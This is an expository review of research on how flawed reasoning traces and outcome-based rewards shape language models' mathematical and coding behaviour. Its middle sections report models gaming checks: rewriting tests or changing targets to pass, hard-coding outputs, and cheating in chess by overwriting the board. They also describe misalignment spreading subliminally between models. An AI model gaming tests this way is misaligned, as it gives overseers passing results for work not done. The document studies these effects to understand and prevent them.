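In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B the first step of a solution with one deliberate mistake in it, let the model continue, and rewarded it only if its final answer was correct. The faulty step was part of the prompt, so the model was not rewarded for writing it.

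When test solutions began with a mistake, the model trained on solutions with mistakes reached the correct answer 24% of the time, compared with 19% after the same training without mistakes and 20% before any training. On ordinary problems, both trained versions scored 41%. With only 100 test problems, the 5-point gap between the trained versions could easily be chance. On the problems that began with a mistake, training on misapplied rules and unjustified steps gave 23% and training on calculation errors gave 21%, but these differences are even less certain. Even the best version got far fewer answers right after a bad first step than when it started from scratch.

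## Bad habits learned from reasoning whose outcomes were acceptable

Keeping only the reasoning traces that end in a correct answer removes most algebra misconceptions. Similar filters, such as keeping only programs that pass their tests, work less well against *reward hacking*, satisfying the test without doing the task. For example, a model might write a "sorting" function that hard-codes the expected outputs for the three lists in the test. Like a misconception, this is a consistent faulty procedure, but its results pass the test.

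### Cheats that pass the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that they could solve or cheat on. The model receives two short Python files. One contains a puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96 using each number once, with a blank for the expression. The other contains the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle (83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57), or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The *proxy reward* depends on whether the returned test passes, and the *true reward* depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle. A response that earns only the proxy reward counts as a cheat.

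The researchers collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned other models on this data, then trained them by reinforcement learning with the proxy reward.

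Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. Several began to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Without the fine-tuning stage, the same model learned to solve the puzzles. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Even with fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

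The low rate after fine-tuning fits the frequency argument for training errors, since a model that matches its data would cheat about 1% of the time. Even at that rate, the model cheats often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. The models made eight attempts at each puzzle, so a model that cheats 1.2% of the time would cheat at least once on about 9% of puzzles. A developer who tested the model between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could easily have missed the cheating.

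The filter may also have made the lesson more consistent. It removed about 400 responses that failed the test. If these were mostly honest failures, o4-mini cheated in about a third of the attempts in which it didn't solve the puzzle. After filtering, every such attempt left in the data was a cheat, so the examples consistently showed the model tampering with the files when it couldn't solve the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues don't make this argument, but researchers could test it by putting the honest failures back in the training data.

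A further experiment used training sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained on a higher share of cheats generally started cheating earlier. With 100 cheats among the 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time, although it had not learned to cheat from nearly twice as many cheats spread through the full data set. For this model, the share of cheats seems to have mattered more than their number.

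The type of cheating also seems to have come from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had often done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target. The two models differ in size, which could also explain the difference.

The habit spread to other programming problems in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the researchers showed the models a few tests and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be cheats rose from 3% before either training stage to 38% after both. One task asked for the largest number below *n* that divides *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1.

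A better check of outcomes solved the problem in this case. When the researchers used the true reward to remove the cheats before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Lowering the reward for cheats also kept cheating below 20%, and the model still improved. Strict warnings in the prompt reduced cheating too, but the model stopped solving puzzles.

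These experiments don't show that the models learned the habit from the reasoning. The edited files contain the cheats, so a model might have learned just as much from the files alone.

### Honest programs with reasoning about cheating

Even when every outcome is checked correctly, the training data can contain reasoning that encourages cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions to programming problems, and the model cheated more than it had before.

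Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so an honest program would fail it. A program could cheat by treating that test's input as a special case and returning the wrong value the test required. To create the training data, the researchers added a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's request) that told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests, even if that required special cases, and said it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems, reasoning and programs.

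They call this change of prompt *re-contextualisation*. On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more than the original. When they kept the system prompt during training, cheating fell.

Half of the reasoning traces in the training examples mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. One test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The trace for that example described the mistake and a possible workaround, but the program correctly returned the minimum. Another trace contained a plan to return the first of three numbers to satisfy a faulty test, but the program that followed correctly found the maximum.

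The fine-tuning loss may explain why such examples could increase cheating. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote honest programs even when the prompt encouraged cheating, so the programs probably added little to the loss. Without that prompt, the model would be much less likely to write about getting past a faulty test, so that part of the trace would add more to the loss. Training would then make the model think more often about passing tests. Since models tend to write answers that agree with their reasoning, some of those thoughts would lead to cheating.

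The traces in this data don't follow a single wrong rule, and most look innocent. In a random sample of ten, Azarbal judged two suspicious and one borderline. The model therefore learned a tendency to consider cheating, which is less specific than a misconception about brackets.

### Objections to the result

The filter relied on a language model's judgement and may have missed some cheats. Azarbal read many of the 146 examples, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three more cheats. The researchers had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which was the cheat. The Countdown-Code results also make missed cheats an unlikely explanation, because models trained on a data set with about 1% cheats almost never cheated until reinforcement learning began.

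The filter could also have changed the mix of problems. If it had mainly removed problems where the model tended to cheat, the remaining examples might have come from problems where the model could discuss cheating but not do it. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this risk, because even problems that often led to cheating would usually get at least one honest response.

The change of prompt makes one comparison misleading. Azarbal and colleagues report that re-contextualised training on honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats. But ordinary training kept the system prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model could learn to cheat only when given that prompt. A commenter on the post pointed out that anyone who wanted to train a cheating model would leave the prompt out. When the researchers left it out, training on cheats produced the most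 cheating.

Another commenter noted that developers already use a similar method on purpose. They generate responses with a helpful prompt, then train a model to give those responses without it. Some lasting effect from a prompt encouraging cheating is therefore unsurprising, but it is surprising that the effect persisted after every response that involved cheating was removed.

Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions had mixed effects on other models, increasing cheating in GPT-4o but reducing it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. The new reasoning may have the most influence on a model that rarely reasons about cheating, while the honest programs may matter more for one that often cheats. In every model, re-contextualised training led to more cheating than training with the original prompt.

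That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning either. Training with the original prompt teaches a model to be honest even when told to cheat, which could by itself reduce cheating. A better control would use honest solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote without that prompt. Their traces should mention passing tests less, and the training prompt would be the same in both conditions.

The most important missing comparison is training on the 146 programs without their reasoning. Several commenters suggested it, and one guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative.

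The closest later experiment, run on DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Conditional misalignment*, gave the opposite result in a different setting. The training prompt asked for wrong answers, and deleting the reasoning from the training responses raised the rate of misaligned answers from 3.1% to 6.3%. That reasoning had given a harmless explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user wanted them. In the programming data, some of the reasoning was harmful even though the answers were harmless. Reasoning might therefore either increase or reduce a bad habit, depending on the reason given for the answer.

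Azarbal also predicted that removing half of the traces that mention tests, and no others, would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. The smaller predicted reduction for GPT-4o-mini is consistent with the habit also spreading in a way that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it write number sequences, code or reasoning traces. They filtered out references to the trait, dropped reasoning traces with wrong answers, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's traces still inherited its misalignment,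 as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both come from the same base model. For example, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the student isn't picking up a hidden message that any reader could decode. One hypothesis is that making some tokens more likely unavoidably makes certain unrelated ones more likely too. A student that shares its teacher's links between tokens would then acquire the trait as a side effect of matching the teacher's text.

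In Azarbal and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was trained on data it had written itself, so its increase in cheating could be partly subliminal. The researchers concluded that the effect wasn't purely subliminal, because re-contextualised training led to more cheating than training with the original prompt in every model, and they didn't expect subliminal learning to work on a different base model. Training on the programs alone would also help test this. If cheating still rose in GPT-4o-mini but not in GPT-4o, that would suggest subliminal learning.

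Dubiński and colleagues showed that a tendency to cheat can spread from one model to another without any reasoning text. Their teacher model tried to cheat in every game of chess against a strong program, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified model, or from teachers with random modifications, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

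At each position in the number sequences, these students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, not just the token it generated. Developers who buy or download reasoning traces usually have only the text.

Subliminal learning from text alone is less reliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on how many parameters were trained with LoRA and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

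Subliminal learning also depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model but found almost none in Ministral 8B. These two follow-up studies used number sequences and, in one case, chess moves, so they don't show how reliably traits pass through reasoning traces, which are longer and give the teacher more choice of words.

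A student model can become misaligned even when it writes its own training text. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher score the tokens in the student's responses, and the student became more misaligned than it did after fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. They also cite a study of reward hacking in a production training pipeline, in which filtering out the episodes with cheating did not remove the later misalignment. Training with an aligned teacher, however, restored the alignment of misaligned students.

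### Could a misconception spread through correct solutions?

Two of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments involved skills with exact right answers, though none of these studies tested an algebra misconception. In the first, they trained a teacher model to imitate a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others. They then trained student models on the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, with all digits removed. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned to answer with four numbers but learned nothing useful about their values.

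The second skill was counting how often a letter appears in a list of words. The original model did this correctly 27.3% of the time. After training only on the text of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, the student was correct 59.8% of the time in the best setup. The researchers describe this as strengthening an ability the model already had.

Expanding brackets wrongly is probably between these two skills. The model already knows the correct operation, and the misconception changes it only slightly, but the student would have to learn that exact change. Researchers could train a teacher to multiply only the second term in a bracket, then have it write solutions to equations without brackets. They would keep only the solutions in which every step is correct, so neither an answer check nor a model that checks each step would find anything to remove. If a student trained on these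 solutions made the teacher's error when expanding brackets, but only when it shared the teacher's base model, the misconception would have spread through correct reasoning.

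## Reinforcement learning with rewards for answers or for steps

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts at each problem. If the model has learned a wrong rule, some of those attempts will use it. Whether the model keeps the rule depends on the rewards those attempts receive.

### How a reward reaches a single step

Outcome rewards depend only on the final answer, while process rewards score each step. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step made an attempt succeed or fail. Process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect.

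Most recent experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with outcome rewards, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the tokens of any wrong step.

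Suppose a model makes four attempts at 4x = 2(x + 3), where the answer is x = 3:

| Attempt | After expanding the bracket | After collecting x | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if a checker rejects attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x = 2x + 6 | 2x = 6 | x = 3 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 4x = 2x + 3 | 2x = 3 | x = 3 | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 4x = 2x + 3 | 2x = 3 | x = 1.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
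| 4 | 4x = 2x + 6 | 2x = 6 | x = 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Attempt 2 contains two misconceptions that cancel out, so it gets the same reward as the sound solution. Attempt 4 expands the bracket correctly, but training discourages that line too because the final answer is wrong. The faulty and correct expansions each appear once with an advantage of +1 and once with −1, so overall this group teaches the model nothing about expanding brackets.

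The last column applies formulas from *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) for the case where one rewarded attempt has flawed reasoning. If a checker detected the flaw in attempt 2, the advantages of all four attempts would change. The correct expansion would get a total of +1.15 and the faulty one −1.15, so training on the group would now favour the correct rule.

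Process rewards can directly distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the version of GRPO for process rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from that point on. Suppose a line scores 1 if it follows from the line before and 0 if it doesn't. Eight of the twelve lines in the table are valid, so after normalising, a valid line scores +0.71 and an invalid one −1.41. The correct expansion in attempt 1 then gets an advantage of +2.12, and the faulty one in attempt 2 gets −2.12.

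But the faulty expansion in attempt 3 gets 0, because the two valid lines after it offset the penalty. With a third valid line, its score would be positive. This scoring rule is too lenient on errors that propagate, because valid algebra often follows them. Marking every line after the first mistake as wrong, as Uesato and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The example also suggests a general rule for outcome rewards. If a share $p$ of all attempts at a problem succeed, and a share $p_s$ of those containing a particular step succeed, the average advantage of attempts with that step in a large group is

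$$\frac{p_s-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Outcome rewards discourage a wrong step if it makes success less likely than usual, reinforce it if it makes success more likely, and have no consistent effect on it if it doesn't change the chance of success. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

### Similar answers, different steps

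In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems in GSM8K. For the outcome-based version, they prompted the model with five worked examples, then repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For the process-based version, they fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) chose one.

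| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
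| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar shares of wrong answers, but the outcome-based models wrote many more wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. The paper's abstract reports a more striking fall, from 14.0% to 3.4%, but this doesn't compare outcome with process feedback. The 14.0% is for PaLM, an earlier and larger model that other researchers had only prompted. The 3.4% is for a model fine-tuned on human solutions and then trained with rewards from a reward model that had learned from outcomes.

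The step error rates are also uncertain, because they rest on two people's ratings of 200 problems per model. For the 19.8% figure, both raters found an error in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Some errors were in the wording. In an example chosen because it was bad, the model was working out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". A model trained on human solutions would probably write more naturally, which could account for part of its advantage.

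The scores of the reward model trained on outcomes agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. When they used this kind of reward model in training instead of checking answers directly, the share of right answers reached through wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

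*Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) used much more data and harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. They used it only to choose among finished solutions and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. The reward model chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it chose a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

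Those two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller but fairer comparison. They used the large reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Labels for individual steps worked best. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than from checking the final answer, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the amount of data, since a few step labels and many outcome labels gave similar results in their experiment too.

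Both projects collected most of their step labels where the model had gone wrong. Uesato and colleagues labelled solutions only for problems where the majority answer was wrong, and only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* reached the right answer. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it provides few examples of solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step.

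### Do outcome rewards improve reasoning anyway?

*FAPO* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning in reinforcement learning, notes that in some cases up to half of models' right answers come from unreliable reasoning such as guessing, and that outcome rewards reinforce this reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues more optimistically that rewarding right answers also promotes correct reasoning.

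Rewarding only final answers can favour sound reasoning on average while still rewarding every unsound attempt that reaches the right answer. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are unsound and reach it 20% of the time. The overall success rate is then 48%, and a quarter of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. Sound attempts have an average advantage of +0.84, and unsound ones −0.56.

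Some unsound methods often reach the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers that Qwen3-4B reached through faulty reasoning after training with outcome rewards. They sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

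The researchers suspect that the model often remembered the answer from its original training. When they made it answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. These results describe the model after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how many of the flaws it had beforehand.

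Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with scores from a model that judged each whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The share of competition problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The rubrics also give the model much more information about each problem than a final answer does, so the gain may not come only from penalising flaws.

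Rewarding steps doesn't always improve them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with five mixtures of rewards. The process reward was the share of a model's steps whose results matched the reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and, where available, the share of traces judged valid on a sample of 45 questions.

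| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |

According to the abstract, process rewards produce more valid steps than outcome rewards, but these results suggest the opposite. The process-only model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions and often contained contradictions. Matching a number in the reference solution is a weak test of a step, because the model can write the right number without deriving it from the previous line. The process reward also uses full worked solutions, so the 10-point gain in accuracy partly reflects extra information. With only 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% validity is eight traces.

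### Undoing faulty fine-tuning

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether outcome rewards can repair a model that has trained on wrong solutions. They used the base version of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, they first examined 601 of the model's own wrong solutions, and found that six types of error covered 93.5% of them:

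- a wrong result for a calculation
- an invented number
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem or an earlier step in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra operation
- a missing operation

A program inserted one type of error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated any later steps from the wrong result. For example, in one problem, the 12 pupils with brown eyes make up two thirds of the class. The correct last step is 12 × 3/2 = 18, and the error replaces the division with multiplication, giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

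The researchers also varied steps and answers separately. Some solutions had wrong steps and a wrong answer, some had wrong steps but the correct answer, and some had correct steps but a wrong answer. They used ten shares of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. With six types of error, two positions and three combinations of steps and answers, this made 360 training sets, plus one with only clean solutions. They fine-tuned the model on each set, then trained it with GRPO on clean problems, sampling eight attempts per problem and rewarding correct answers.

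The main measure was *pass@2*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts gets it right.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Worst corrupted set at each stage | 0.04% | 58.88% |
| Eight correct minimal traces | – | 60.93% |
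| Eight incorrect minimal traces | – | 69.30% |

Fine-tuning on corrupted data did lasting damage to almost none of the models. In the appendix's comparison of the models before GRPO, correct steps with wrong answers lowered accuracy the most, followed by wrong steps with wrong answers, then wrong steps with correct answers. Errors in the first equation did more damage than errors in the last. Invented numbers did less damage than the other types of error. This fits the frequency argument, because the program drew them at random from 1 to 1,000, but wrong calculation results were also random and did more damage.

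The recovery from 0.04% is surprising, since a model that inaccurate would get a right answer in only about one in 600 groups of eight attempts. The correct attempt in such a group has an advantage of +2.65. If the worst set had correct steps and wrong answers, the model also had little to relearn, because it could already write the solution and only had to copy the result.

The *minimal traces* in the last two rows teach only a format. Each contains an addition problem, one line of working and an answer, and in the incorrect version the answer is a random number, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. Format probably explains much of the gap with GRPO alone, because the grader accepted only answers written in the exact format required. When the model had 32 attempts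 per problem instead of two, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, and the other starting points scored less than 10 percentage points higher. It isn't clear why eight incorrect traces worked better than eight correct ones, and the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers also found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. This is largely because accuracy recovered to close to 60% in every case, which left little variation to predict.

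Some of the corruptions resemble misconceptions, such as swapped operations, which follow a consistent wrong rule. Outcome rewards restored the accuracy of a model trained only on solutions with this error. But Misra and colleagues didn't measure whether the steps were valid, which matters most for the models trained on wrong steps with correct answers. Such a model might write that the class has 72 pupils and then give the correct answer, 18. If it can work out 18 from the earlier lines, the outcome reward doesn't penalize the 72. GSM8K solutions mark their calculations, so a program could count how many of these errors remain after GRPO.

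The study covers one small model and one set of easy problems, and its rewards were accurate. In Countdown-Code, where cheating also earned the reward, the same sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made a rare form of cheating common. Rewards used in practice often fall between these two cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that 8.82% of the programs that earned a reward from an incomplete set of tests failed a stricter set. In an audit of 2,821 of the programs that failed, about 48% were actually wrong, while many of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests.

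### Can a model check the steps?

Rewarding the steps of every attempt requires an automatic checker. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, argue that outcome rewards can train one. Their checker reads a solution it did not write, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution's outcome is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right. Nobody checks its step labels, but GRPO gives them the same advantage as the rest of its response.

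The argument requires a tight link between steps and outcomes. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the checker's written reasoning, $R$ its internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the amount of information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about which steps are valid. The right side is the checker's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, minus a penalty for its remaining errors and minus the uncertainty that would be left even if it knew every step label. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the checker can't tell in advance which ones. The uncertainty before reasoning is then 1 bit, and the penalty for a 10% error rate is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning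 must add at least 0.53 bits of information about them. If knowing the steps leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning adds any information about them.

Even a tight link doesn't guarantee that the checker finds the faulty step. If the steps determine the outcome, the checker can satisfy the bound by giving only the correct verdict, because the verdict itself carries information about the steps. The evidence that these checkers locate errors is experimental. After training on 3,200 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Its accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns and a failure may not come from one bad step.

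Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at predicting outcomes during the same training, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions. If the outcome label records only whether the final answer is right, the method also withholds the reward from a checker that rejects a solution with a right answer because of a faulty step.

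Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested four models built to judge solutions, three of which check individual steps. The test used 1,001 mathematics solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers. They made these from correct solutions by removing a step, shuffling the steps, removing a necessary fact from the question, or replacing the derivation with circular reasoning. The models graded between 41.6% and 67.8% of these solutions correctly, compared with between 69.5% and 93.8% when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

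A common way to label steps without human help is to have a model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model often repairs a bad step and still reaches the right answer, so the bad step gets a good label. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on these labels teaches step checkers to favour right answers.

General reasoning models have a similar weakness. The best of nine, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4% of the flawed solutions, while GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. People recognised 74.5% of an easier set. Giving a model the correct answer doesn't reliably help it find faulty steps. When Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, they found no significant change in 11 of 12 comparisons.

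The results of Sun and colleagues may not apply directly to misconceptions, because the flaws they studied are mostly gaps or ordering problems, not false statements. The step checkers did worst when a step was missing, and people did little better than chance on those cases. A false statement such as 5x = 4x + 6 should be easier to catch. The solutions with wrong answers contained other kinds of error, so the two sets differ in more than their answers.

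To isolate the effect of the final answer, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each answer. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them, although the reasoning was the same. Some of these rejections are justified because the new answer no longer follows from the last step, but the solutions were already flawed when the models accepted them.

An imperfect checker can still help. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions with right answers contain a flawed step, about the rate in Uesato and colleagues' outcome-based model. One of the step checkers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 67.8% of such flawed solutions and accepted 79.3% of the sound ones. If it performed as well here, rewarding only the solutions it accepted would cut the flawed share of rewarded solutions from 20% to about 9%, but about a fifth of the sound solutions would go unrewarded.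 This calculation holds only at the start of training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit a checker's consistent mistakes, and the flaws the checker misses would then become more common.

*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) tests an additional reward for agreement between a model's attempts at the same problem. This should work better against random mistakes than against systematic ones, because attempts that follow the same wrong rule will agree.

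### Which errors outcome rewards leave behind

Outcome rewards should remove most of the algebra misconceptions that Liu and colleagues taught their models, because those errors usually lead to wrong answers. This requires training problems where the misconception applies and at least some attempts that avoid it. If a model followed a misconception on 94.5% of its attempts at every such problem, about 64% of groups of eight attempts would contain only attempts that follow it, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Training on the other groups would weaken the misconception, so later groups would contain more correct attempts.

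Outcome rewards do little to remove errors that don't affect the answer, such as a false line that the model ignores or the unnecessary calculations that Puduppully and colleagues taught alongside correct answers. They can also strengthen an error that produces correct answers more often than the model's other methods. Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x loses the solution x = 0, but if every training problem asks for the positive solution, this shortcut always gives the right answer. A model that makes mistakes when it factors the equation will succeed more often with the shortcut, so training will favour it. The shortcut will start to give wrong answers only when a problem asks for all the solutions.
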